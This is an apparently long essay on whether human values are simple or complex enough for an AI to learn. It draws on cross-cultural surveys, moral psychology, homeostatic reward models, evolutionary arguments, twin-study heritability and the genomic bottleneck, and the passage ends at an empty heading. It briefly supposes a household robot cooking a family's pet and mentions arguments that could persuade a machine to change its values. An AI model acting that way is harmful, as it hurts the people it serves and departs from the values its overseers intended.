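In *Whence differences in value priorities*, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011) asked how much of the disagreement about values lies between countries and how much lies between people in the same country. They used three survey data sets, covering 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Values to do with autonomy, competence and relationships rank high nearly everywhere.

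The share of the variance that lies between countries is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the first variance is that of the countries' averages and the second that of individuals around their own country's average. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, give its size in Schwartz's data as 6% to 26%, depending on the type of value. To see what this means, take one country whose average is a standard deviation above the international mean and another whose average is a standard deviation below it, and draw one person at random from each. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both countries, the person from the first country will have the higher score about 64% of the time at the low end of that range, and 80% at the high end. A coin would be right half the time. Nationality is therefore a poor guide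 to any one person's values.

People in different countries also rank values similarly. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared samples from more than 50 countries. On average, people ranked benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with this average ranking.

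These findings conflict less with the experiments than they seem to. In the fifteen societies, group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers, which is within the range Smith and Bond report for values. Average offers differed by a factor of two between societies, but individual offers within each society varied even more. A widening gap between countries is also not necessarily large. If differences between countries accounted for 3% of the variance in answers to some question, a 141% increase in the spread of national averages would raise that share to about 15%, assuming people within each country disagreed as much as before.

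Norms can also differ sharply where abstract values do not, partly because people can apply the same abstract value in different ways. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that pollutes a region and employs the people who live there. One person defends it and another opposes it, both out of concern for the community. Different beliefs about facts can also lead to different norms, and in these cases more knowledge can produce agreement. According to the essay on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, legislators with very different politics turned against leaded petrol once it was clear that it damaged children's brains. Norms also tend to be all or nothing, while values come in degrees, so conformity can turn a modest difference in what people prefer into a rule in one place and its opposite in another, as it did in the two groups that started at 60% and 40%.

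The agreement may be partly due to vague wording. Almost anyone will call helpfulness important, and a ranking doesn't record whether they think strangers or slaves should be helped. All these surveys also sampled national populations, and two of the larger samples consisted of students and teachers, who have schooling in common. Fischer and Schwartz found one exception to the consensus, in values to do with conformity, which do seem to be shared mainly within a culture. Jackson and Medvedev also found countries moving apart on obedience in children, among other questions, so culture may shape values about conformity more than any others.

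Tzeng and Dignum's strong form of the claim fails, at least for broad priorities, which look too similar across countries for culture alone to have produced them. Culture has much more influence on the norms that apply those priorities, on who is entitled to protection, and on what happens to people who disobey.

### One group at one date

A designer who writes values down has to choose how concrete to be. "Benevolence matters more than power" would have suited most countries for as long as they have been surveyed, but it is too general to settle whether a factory should close. "Teach children to obey" is specific enough to settle some cases, but support for it varies by place and time. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, about the same share of people in each country thought obedience important in a child. By the latest surveys, that share had fallen by more than half in Australia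 and risen by half in Pakistan. Any fixed text detailed enough to decide such cases records what most members of one group thought at one date, and leaves out the members who disagreed.

Tzeng and Dignum conclude that AI systems should adapt as values change. That avoids the outdated text, but someone still has to decide which changes the system should follow. An opinion may shift because people learned that lead is poisonous, because an admired person held it, because a government promoted it, or because the people who held the older view died. A survey would show the same shift in each case. A system that only tracked what most people accept would have condoned slavery for as long as most people did, and if it also advised them, it could have helped preserve that view.

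## The claim that values have a simple structure

People with the same concerns can follow very different norms, so some researchers have looked for a short list of concerns behind them. Others have looked for a short description of what produces values, such as the body's set points or natural selection. If either search succeeded, a designer would have far less to specify than the number of human customs suggests.

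### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz reasoned that all people have bodily needs, have to coordinate with others, and need their groups to survive. From these demands he derived ten types of value, which he arranged in a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring types share a motive. Achievement and power, for example, both concern a person's standing relative to others. Types on opposite sides conflict. For example, somebody who pursues success at other people's expense can't easily look after them at the same time.

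To test this, Schwartz had people rate several dozen values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7. A computer program then placed the values on a flat map, putting two values close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. By 1994 he had 97 samples from 44 countries, and in most of them he could divide the map into wedges in roughly the predicted order. Neighbouring types often overlapped, but opposite types seldom did. The analyst decides where to draw the boundaries, which makes it easier to find the expected pattern.

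The circle also makes a prediction that is easier to disprove. If a trait correlates most positively with one type of value, its correlation with the other types should fall steadily in both directions around the circle and be lowest on the opposite side. Religious commitment fits this fairly well, since it correlates most positively with tradition and most negatively with hedonism.

An idealised version of the circle shows how compact a description of someone's values could be:

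$$v_i = a + b\cos(\theta_i - \varphi)$$

Here *v* is the person's rating of a type, *θ* is that type's position on the circle, *φ* is the direction the person favours, *b* is how strongly they favour it, and *a* is their average rating. Suppose the ten types are evenly spaced, and a person with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2 favours benevolence. The formula gives benevolence a rating of 6, its neighbours tradition and universalism 5.6 each, and achievement, directly opposite, 2. All ten ratings follow from three numbers, *a*, *b* and *φ*. Real people fit less neatly, and some care a great deal about both achievement and benevolence. The number ten is also partly a matter of convenience, since Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19 narrower values.

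### Moral foundations and problems of cooperation

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues have developed since 2004, covers only moral values. It traces them to a few inborn kinds of reaction. The original list was care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. The theory predicts that every culture builds its morality on these foundations, but that cultures and political camps rely on them to different degrees. In American surveys, conservatives do give loyalty, authority and purity more weight than liberals do.

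The evidence for exactly five foundations is weaker. In 2020 Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier analysed answers from 27 countries to the theory's questionnaire and found little support for a five-part structure. *Separate and unequal*, a 2026 paper on how people judge one another's morals, lists six foundations in the current version of the theory, which distinguishes treating people equally from rewarding them in proportion to their contributions.

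Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, derive their list from game theory. In some games one player's gain is the other's loss, but in others both can gain if they solve a particular problem. Suppose two men claim the same canoe. If they fight, both may get hurt. If each can see who is stronger and the weaker man gives way, they avoid the fight, so a group benefits from admiring both displays of strength and acts of deference. The men could also share the canoe, or leave it with whoever had it first. These solutions correspond to bravery, respect, fairness and property rights. Family values, group loyalty and reciprocity solve problems that arise with relatives, joint ventures and the exchange of favours. The theory predicts that people in every culture regard all seven kinds of behaviour as good.

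The researchers tested this on ethnographies, the written accounts of field researchers, from 60 societies in six regions. Vridar's blog post *universals of morality without god* (2024) quotes the totals from a later book by Whitehouse. Whitehouse and his colleagues found 962 judgements of the seven behaviours in 3,460 paragraphs from 400 documents, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from an island in Micronesia where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. An article on the website Prosocial World (2018) concludes that there is "a common core of universal moral principles".

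Older surveys that Curry and colleagues cite in support look less uniform. Their theory counts revenge as a form of reciprocity, but only 48 of 80 cultures prescribe revenge, and only 90 of 168 regard vengeance by a kin group as legitimate. A society that merely tolerates revenge lowers these older counts but may add no unfavourable judgement to Curry and colleagues' own count. Their near-perfect score therefore shows that people seldom condemn these behaviours as such, which is a weaker result than agreement on when to practise them.

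In a 2024 follow-up (listed on the University of Oxford's *About the Lab* page), Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a computer to search accounts of 256 societies for words connected with the seven values. They found most of the seven in most societies. Counting words is a good way to cover many societies, but it shows only that a topic comes up. People may mention property to praise it or to complain about it.

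The two theories also differ on what belongs on the list. Curry and colleagues object that moral foundations theory leaves out bravery, property and duties to relatives, and that it fails to distinguish returning a favour from dividing things fairly. They also reject purity as a separate domain, because it has no clear connection with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, objects that a theory based on cooperation neglects disgust. A religious ban on meat is easy to classify under purity. It can also count as cooperation, because Curry and colleagues include adopting local conventions under group loyalty, but by that reasoning every local norm counts as cooperation, whatever it requires.

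### The stolen sheep

In the *Analects*, the governor of She tells Confucius about a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among upright people where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other. Both speakers presumably value family and disapprove of theft. A researcher who recorded only whether they approved of helping relatives and respecting property would find that they agreed completely.

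Curry and colleagues deal with such conflicts in a footnote, and their test is always whether the behavior promotes cooperation. They predict that people condemn a cooperative act only when it comes at the expense of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Similarly, people approve of an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime because her disobedience serves a larger form of cooperation.

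This theory of value is very short, but the governor and Confucius could both accept its test and still disagree. The governor might think that cooperation depends on strangers being able to trust the law, while Confucius might think that nobody learns to cooperate without trust at home. Deciding between them would require a way to measure which form of cooperation is larger, and the footnote doesn't provide one.

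Schwartz's circle predicts which values will tend to conflict, but not which should take priority. A designer could try to specify this by ranking the ten types. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, so recording one takes only 22 bits. But under a strict ranking, the slightest gain in a higher value outweighs any loss in a lower one. Yet a son who would hide a parent's theft of a sheep might still report the parent for murder, so the designer also has to specify how much of each value is at stake in every option, and there is no obvious short way to do that.

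### Reward as a return to the set point

Animals constantly have to settle conflicts between bodily needs, and here there is a candidate for a short rule. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of regulated quantities *h*, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point *h\**. The animal's overall drive *D* is its distance from the set points, and the reward *r* for an outcome is the amount by which that outcome reduces the distance:

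$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}, \qquad r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

*H* is the whole internal state, *K* is the change that the outcome makes to it, and *m* and *n* are adjustable exponents. When both are 2, *D* is the ordinary straight-line distance. (The paper gives 1 for this case, but that produces the plain sum of the deviations.)

Suppose an animal is 3 units too cold and 4 units short of food. Its distance from the set points is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A full meal removes the hunger and reduces the distance to 3, so the reward is 2. If the animal is not cold when it eats the same meal, its distance falls from 4 to 0 and the reward is 4. The value of the meal therefore depends on needs that the meal does not affect. Animal experiments show effects of this kind. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

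The same rule can determine what the animal should do first. If it eats and then warms itself, it gets rewards of 2 and 3. If it warms itself and then eats, it gets 1 and 4. Both orders add up to 5, but animals give less weight to later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, eating first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 and warming first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The general relation, with *γ* for the weight that remains after one step of delay, is

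$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The starting distance is fixed, so an animal that maximizes its discounted reward also minimizes its discounted deviations. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for continuous time and use it to explain why animals discount the future at all. Without discounting, a route that took the animal close to starvation would be as good as a safe one if both ended in the same state.

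Larger exponents bring the model closer to real behaviour. With *n* at 4 and *m* at 2, an animal that is 4 units short of food and has no other need gets rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1 from four successive one-unit portions, so food is worth more to a hungrier animal. The model also predicts that animals avoid risk, because two certain portions are worth 12, while an even chance of four portions or none is worth 8 on average.

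The model reproduces several experimental results. In one experiment, animals were injected with alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to work for water they could drink but not for water that went straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin explain this difference by assuming that animals estimate from taste how much an outcome will help them. That would also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing even though it isn't.

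In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested the model on rats that were short of salt. These rats prefer sodium to potassium, but they drink lithium as readily as sodium because it tastes the same to them. The researchers fitted the model to the rats' choices between sodium and potassium. Its simulations also matched dopamine recordings, which showed a stronger response to sodium in rats that lacked it. These results are good support for the model, but they cover only one need in one species.

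For ten needs, the rule requires ten set points, two exponents and ten conversion rates to compare the needs, such as how many degrees of cold are as bad as one missed meal. That is only 22 numbers, but the rule gives a plate of meat the same reward of 4 as any other full meal, even when the person eating it is a guest whose religion forbids meat. A modeller could add a dimension for religious duty with its own set point, and others for fairness and friendship. But nobody has measured set points for duty or fairness, and a formula with a new dimension for every value would no longer be short.

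### What people share with other mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) start from emotions as well as bodily needs. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

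They would give an AI a goal structure based on such systems as a rough first guess, which it would refine by studying literature, films and the news. In one of their examples, a household robot cooks the family's pet because it recognises the pet's nutritional value but not what the pet means to the family. If the robot started with something like care and grief, it might need fewer examples to learn that families don't eat their pets. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical systems, one with the mammalian starting point and one without, and comparing how many examples each needs.

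The biology also needs checking. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) wrote that doubts about the reproducibility of biological and psychological research were a key obstacle, and they began collecting suggestions for studies to replicate. They also proposed a second division of values, with a separate category for drives that humans have elaborated in their own way, such as storytelling and gift-giving, so the data are evidently compatible with more than one division.

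The list of seven systems is short, but Chen and Macosko expect the brain regions behind such drives to contain hundreds of small circuits. The length of the whole description depends mainly on the cultural history, which the proposal leaves for the machine to learn. Sarma and Hay hope that a very capable machine would find many cultural conflicts easier to resolve than they look. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, but the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. The sheep thief's son has no such third option, because he must either give evidence or keep quiet.

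### Defining values by how they evolved

Roger Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, gives a short definition of human values instead of a short list. He proposes that they are the evolved adaptations that concern which outcomes people prefer. They include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F, and the compromises that let people live together, such as leaving other people's money in the bank. He would give this definition to an AI that already had the goal of learning human values, so that it knew what to investigate. He considers Yudkowsky's older proposal for this purpose, "coherent extrapolated volition", too vague to start from. That term means roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had developed further together.

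In a reply to a reader, Dearnaley remarks that one description of human values fits into a genome of about 4 gigabytes. The genome is actually less than 800 megabytes, because it has about 3.1 billion letters and each of the four possible letters takes two bits to record. Most of that has nothing to do with values, but the total is still about as much text as 800 long novels. The genome also produces values only in a person who develops in a womb and grows up in a society.

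According to Dearnaley, evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes. Suppose they rank human extinction below both a very free society and a very close-knit one, but don't rank the two societies against each other. A utility function that scores extinction 0, the free society 1 and the close-knit society 2 fits these intuitions, and so does one that swaps the last two scores. He leaves such choices to each society. His definition can therefore rule out catastrophes, but it doesn't settle how to weigh liberty against cohesion, which is the subject of much of politics.

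Dearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology is still plausible stories that researchers have yet to test. A reader also objected that people evolved to favour their own tribe, and that concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, the tribe has to include the whole species. That may be wise, but it corrects an evolved value because of its consequences, and the definition doesn't specify which values to correct. He has the same difficulty with people's appetite for sugar and fat, where he relies on something close to extrapolated volition.

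### Whether an evolved origin justifies a value

Some philosophers think that evolution gives people a reason to doubt their values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the argument with a thought experiment based on one by Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once swallowed a pill designed to give her this belief. The belief may be true, but she no longer has good grounds for it. Proponents of debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill. In a 2006 paper, Sharon Street argued that we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truths exist independently of what people think, evolved values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence.

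Dearnaley says that he is only describing human values, not claiming that they are morally correct. This answers a moral objection to his definition, but not to building a machine that acts on it. Anyone who decides to build one needs some reason to think these values are worth acting on, and the fact that they evolved is not a reason.

Street herself responded by giving up the idea that moral truths are independent of people's attitudes. Nobody worries that people might all be wrong about which greeting is polite, because their attitudes determine what is polite. If morality is like etiquette in this respect, a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral truths as well as different values, so there is no coincidence to explain. A designer could then start from people's actual attitudes but would still have to choose a procedure for reconciling them.

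Narrower debunking arguments target only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for egoistic values but not for impartial concern for everyone's good. If they are right, people should discard some of their varied evolved values, and a fairly simple principle might remain. Dale and Saad stress that all such arguments are extremely controversial, and some philosophers object that the same reasoning would discredit many other beliefs. Dale and Saad think even an unsound argument could matter in practice, because it could persuade a machine to change its values.

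### What would survive reflection

In a LessWrong discussion about whether reflection could reduce people's values to something simple, one contributor agreed with Yudkowsky that evolution gave people many separate desires, but asked whether all of them were values. If people's real values are the ones they would endorse after long reflection, many of their desires might turn out to be mere behaviour. People get bored, for example, but the contributor could find no good reason to want boredom to continue, except perhaps a wish to be seen as someone who likes a challenge.

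One reader asked whether anybody would also discard sympathy for other people. Another thought that simple values were improbable from the start, because a brain full of accidental detail is as unlikely to contain a simple goal as the air in a room is to gather in one corner in a neat grid. The contributor replied that some of that detail clearly doesn't matter, such as the tendency of some people with Tourette's syndrome to swear involuntarily, and that somebody would have to show that a large share of the rest does. This reply seems right as far as it goes, so the evolutionary argument alone can't rule out simple values.

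But reflection may not lead everyone to the same conclusions. A person who already distrusts simple principles will probably keep many values, and a person who likes them may keep only one. Scientists can settle some disagreements by preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but it is much less clear why anyone should prefer the simpler of two values. Arbital argues that finding out the truth has a simple core, Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The rule works for general relativity as well as for the problems hunter-gatherers faced. According to the complexity of value thesis, there is no comparable rule for deciding what to value.

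The most familiar candidate for a simple value is utilitarianism, which says to produce as much well-being as possible. A participant in the LessWrong discussion listed questions this leaves open, including whether to maximise total or average well-being and how to count exact copies of the same mind. Ten billion people at a well-being level of 5 have a higher total than one billion at a level of 8, but a lower average. A programmer would also need a test for pleasure and pain that works on any physical system. If a machine stores its pleasure as a number, the test has to determine whether writing a number ten times larger makes the machine's life ten times better. The participant noted that utilitarians had made little progress on such questions in 60 years, although another reader replied that few of them had tried to write a theory precise enough for a machine.

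## How much genes and experience each explain

Nearly everyone who studies values thinks that both genes and experience shape them, so much of the dispute is about how much each contributes. In his 2022 essay *The heritability of human values*, Miller cited decades of twin research against shard theory, which he read as a new version of the idea that the mind starts out as a nearly blank slate. He argued that if genetic differences between people correlate with differences in their political, religious and moral values, genes must supply more than a few crude rewards.

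### What heritability leaves out

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences:

$$h^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

*V_P* is the variance of a trait in the population, and *V_G* is the part of that variance associated with genetic differences. Anything everyone shares adds nothing to either number. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of the number of fingers is close to zero. Similarly, if everyone inherited an equally strong desire for company, the heritability of that desire would be zero, even if genes produced it entirely.

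Studies of differences between people also can't measure the effect of lessons that everyone learns. *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) found that German parents and their children both rated benevolence high and power lowest. The researchers suggest that parents may teach this ranking because societies work better when people hold it. Inherited motives could also produce it. A study of differences between families can't distinguish these explanations, because the families hardly differ in this ranking.

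Heritability can also change when a society changes, even if nobody's genes do. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Because red hair is genetic, illiteracy there would be heritable, though opening the schools to everyone would end it. For this reason, Fuentes and Bird (2022) call heritability a correlative value and deny that it measures the relative contributions of nature and nurture.

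### From twin correlations to percentages

Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. Write *h²* for the genetic share of the variance, *c²* for the share due to surroundings that make twins alike, and *e²* for everything that makes them differ. The correlations between identical (MZ) and fraternal (DZ) twins are then

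$$r_{MZ} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

and solving for the three shares gives

$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{MZ}$$

Kandler and colleagues gave a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values to 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and to their parents. One scale ran from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (conformity and security). Identical twins' scores on this scale correlated at 0.40. Fraternal twins' scores correlated at 0.17 for same-sex pairs and 0.22 for opposite-sex pairs, or about 0.195 overall. The genetic share is twice the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations, 2 × (0.40 − 0.195) = 0.41. The shared environment's share is 2 × 0.195 − 0.40 = −0.01, effectively zero, and the remaining 0.60 is whatever made identical twins differ. The researchers' fuller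 model, which also used the parents' answers, gave 41% for genes, 0% for shared environment and 59% for the remainder.

These percentages are imprecise. With 138 identical and about 260 fraternal pairs, the usual formula for the error of a correlation gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 78% for the 41% estimate. The fuller model narrows this range by using the parents' data and by assuming that influences too small to detect are zero.

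Parents' answers also help show whether parents pass on values by teaching them. If genes accounted for 41% of the differences and parents taught nothing, parents' and children's answers would still correlate at about 0.2. The actual correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.16, so there is no sign that parents made their children resemble them except through genes. But parents can influence children without making them similar. An adventurous father may inspire one twin and frighten the other, and the model would count his influence as part of *e²*.

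The method also counts some effects of experience as genetic. Curious children get more books and more interesting answers from adults, and identical twins, being equally curious, get similar treatment. Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, points out that the method also counts interactions between genes and shared environment as purely genetic. Suppose a genetic variant makes people open to change only if they grow up in a home full of books. Fraternal twins share the home but often not the variant, while identical twins share both, so the calculation attributes the whole effect to genes.

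### Where the twin studies agree and conflict

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but several other estimates were too close to zero to be significant. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes.

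In the best model from Kandler and colleagues' study, for example, security had a heritability of zero. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, had 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins sort cartoons of people acting on different values. Genes accounted for 47% of the differences in self-enhancement (power and achievement), 31% in conservation and 29% in concern for others, but none in openness to change. They also note that a study of 690 Australian adults, *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, found no genetic contribution to achievement, whereas the German children's scores for achievement had a heritability of 47%.

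Age, culture or the wording of the questions could explain such conflicts, but so could chance. The Israeli sample had only 62 identical pairs. By the same calculation as before, its estimates could be off by about 60 percentage points either way, so an estimate of zero is compatible with the German 41%. Children from religious families gave conservation more importance, and twins share their family's religion, yet the best model showed no effect of the shared environment on conservation. Either the children inherited their parents' conservative leanings, or their upbringing had an effect that the analysis didn't detect, perhaps because the sample was so small.

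Estimates of genetic influence on moral foundations have depended on the test used. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) reports that the only direct test published before it had found little genetic influence. A reply to that earlier test on the website The Righteous Mind objected that its first round had used an improvised, very short questionnaire that barely measured the foundations. A poor questionnaire hides genetic influence because random answers make identical twins look different. If half the variance in the scores is noise, a true heritability of 50% shows up as 25%.

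Later tests found more evidence of heritability. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* used moral dilemmas instead and found consistent evidence. Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, combined two twin studies with 2,020 participants and reported strong heritability for the foundations. Bates also tested utilitarian thinking in Australian twins. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, heritability was 58% for a commitment to everyone's welfare without favouritism and 42% for a willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

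The shared family environment influences religious values more than it influences most psychological traits. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* reports that genes typically explain 30% to 60% of the differences in psychological traits, and the shared environment under 15%. In the one longitudinal twin study of religious values that Uzefovsky and colleagues cite, the shared environment explained 44% of the differences in adolescence and 37% in young adulthood, while heritability rose from 29% to 41%. An older study that included twins raised apart estimated the heritability of adults' religious values at 52%.

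Political attitudes also differ in how they are passed on. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a 2025 study of twins and their families, compared deference to authority and convention with a preference for some groups ranking above others. Genes explained a similar total share of the variation in both attitudes. Parents also passed on authoritarian attitudes through the environment they provided, but their environmental influence on the preference for group hierarchy was negligible.

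These results rule out the view that people's values differ only because of upbringing and culture. They don't support a single percentage for how much of the difference in values genes explain. The exceptions for religion and authoritarianism fit the evidence that norms of conformity vary more between cultures than other values do.

### Inherited drives and learned values

Heritability is less of a problem for shard theory than Miller thought. In a reply to Miller's essay, Pope guessed that genes explain roughly half the variance in a given trait, including values. Shard theory concerns how genes influence values, and Pope thought it ruled out only extreme genetic determinism.

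Learned values can be heritable. Suppose babies differ genetically in how rewarding they find company. These differences contribute a variance of 4 to how much they value friendship as adults, and differences in experience contribute 6. The heritability of valuing friendship is then 4/10, or 40%, even though all these adults learned to value it. A twin study would give the same 40% if genes built the value directly, so researchers can't tell from this figure whether the value was learned or built directly by genes.

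Miller's second argument was that the heritability of many traits rises with age. He cited estimates for intelligence of about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. If genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, he expected heritability to fall. Byrnes expected it to rise under the same assumption. He imagined Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her but who never meets such ideas in a sheltered childhood. As an adult she reads more and meets more people, and eventually finds the ideas that suit her. An identical twin would probably find them too. The example assumes that some inborn reward could make a person receptive to authoritarianism, and Byrnes admitted that he did not know what sort of reward could do this.

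The evidence on values does not clearly favor either genes or experience. Religious values became more heritable between adolescence and adulthood, but authoritarian attitudes did not in the 2025 study. Adults differed more from one another in these attitudes than adolescents did, and the increase came mainly from surroundings that twins shared, which the researchers had not expected.

Miller also cited evidence that genes influence the structure of the cortex, which shard theory treats as starting out random. This fits Byrnes's view that genes determine the layout of the cortex but not the strengths of its connections. Byrnes thinks this layout biases each part of the cortex towards learning certain patterns.

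The remaining disagreement is partly about what to study. Miller complains that once people label something "learned", they stop asking why nearly everybody learns it. He thinks researchers who treated jealousy as merely learned overlooked differences between sexual jealousy and jealousy over resources. Researchers who accept Byrnes's account still have to ask why nearly everybody learns certain things, because the account needs a list of the drives that make some lessons much easier to learn than others.

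### What genome-wide studies recover

Unlike twin studies, which infer genetic influence without examining any genes, genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands or millions of common DNA variants, one at a time, for a correlation with a trait. Researchers then add up a person's variants, weighted by those correlations, to get a polygenic score.

Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019) combined data on more than a million people and found 99 regions of the genome associated with willingness to take risks. The resulting polygenic score predicted at most about 1.6% of the differences between people, well below the trait's heritability of around 30% estimated from twin studies. Benjamin and colleagues (2012) studied economic and political preferences and estimated that all common genetic variants together could in principle account for about half of the heritability found in twin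 studies.

Larger samples should close part of this gap, because most variants have effects too small to measure well. Rare variants that the tests omit may account for another part. But the gap could also mean that twin studies overestimate heritability, as Gusev argues.

*The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to Schwartz's circle, using a polygenic score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and easily upset. The score's association with the values rose and fell in a wave around the circle, as Schwartz's theory predicts. This fits Byrnes's view well, because variants chosen for their link to a temperament were also associated with a whole pattern of values, though it doesn't show that the temperament caused the pattern.

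Miller expects AI systems to predict people's values from their genomes, at least to some degree. Identical twins give an idea of the limits of such predictions. Their scores on the German scale for openness and conservation correlated at 0.40, so one twin's score predicted only 0.40² = 16% of the variance in the other's. More reliable questionnaires would raise that figure. Still, even a system that had a child's entire genome and knew the values of an identical twin raised by the same parents could not reliably infer the child's values without asking the child.

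### What fits in a genome

At two bits for each of its 3.1 billion letters, the human genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome's capacity with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each. Picking out one cell among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

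$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

Pope used a similar comparison to conclude that most of the brain must be learned. A reader replied that a short program can produce a very large output. The genome's size limits how long the description of the innate wiring can be, but not how many connections that description can specify. The genome is too small to list 10¹⁴ arbitrary connections, but it can contain a rule, such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours", that determines a vast number of connections.

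Zador used the bottleneck to argue that animals rely heavily on innate abilities. Spiders hunt without lessons, and colts walk within hours of birth. On his account, evolution encoded the wiring behind these abilities in compact rules. Koulakov, Shuvaev, Lachi and Zador later tested whether such compression works in artificial networks, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They compressed the connection strengths of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, unpacked them, and found that the rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well as the originals without further training.

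The 775 megabytes therefore set an upper limit on the information in the inborn part of human values, including the inborn rules for learning the rest. To work out that part from the genome, a machine would also need to know how a fertilised egg reads its DNA. The genome's size doesn't limit what experience adds, so an adult's values could be much more complex than the genome. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, while describing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions. He likes a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, but he has no genes for liking any of these in particular.

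The limit also doesn't show that inborn drives are few. If a drive took a kilobyte to describe, 1% of the genome could hold 7,750 of them. Turner argues that genes can't aim a circuit at the idea of death because they can't locate where in the brain that idea will form. A larger genome would not make that place easier to find.

Some of what experience adds is the same for everyone. Miller cites the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued that the genome leaves out what a growing child can reliably find in the world. For example, it doesn't have to encode gravity, because every child sees objects fall. A description of adult values might be long partly because it includes such facts, which a machine could learn without studying people's values.

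### Experiences that researchers can identify

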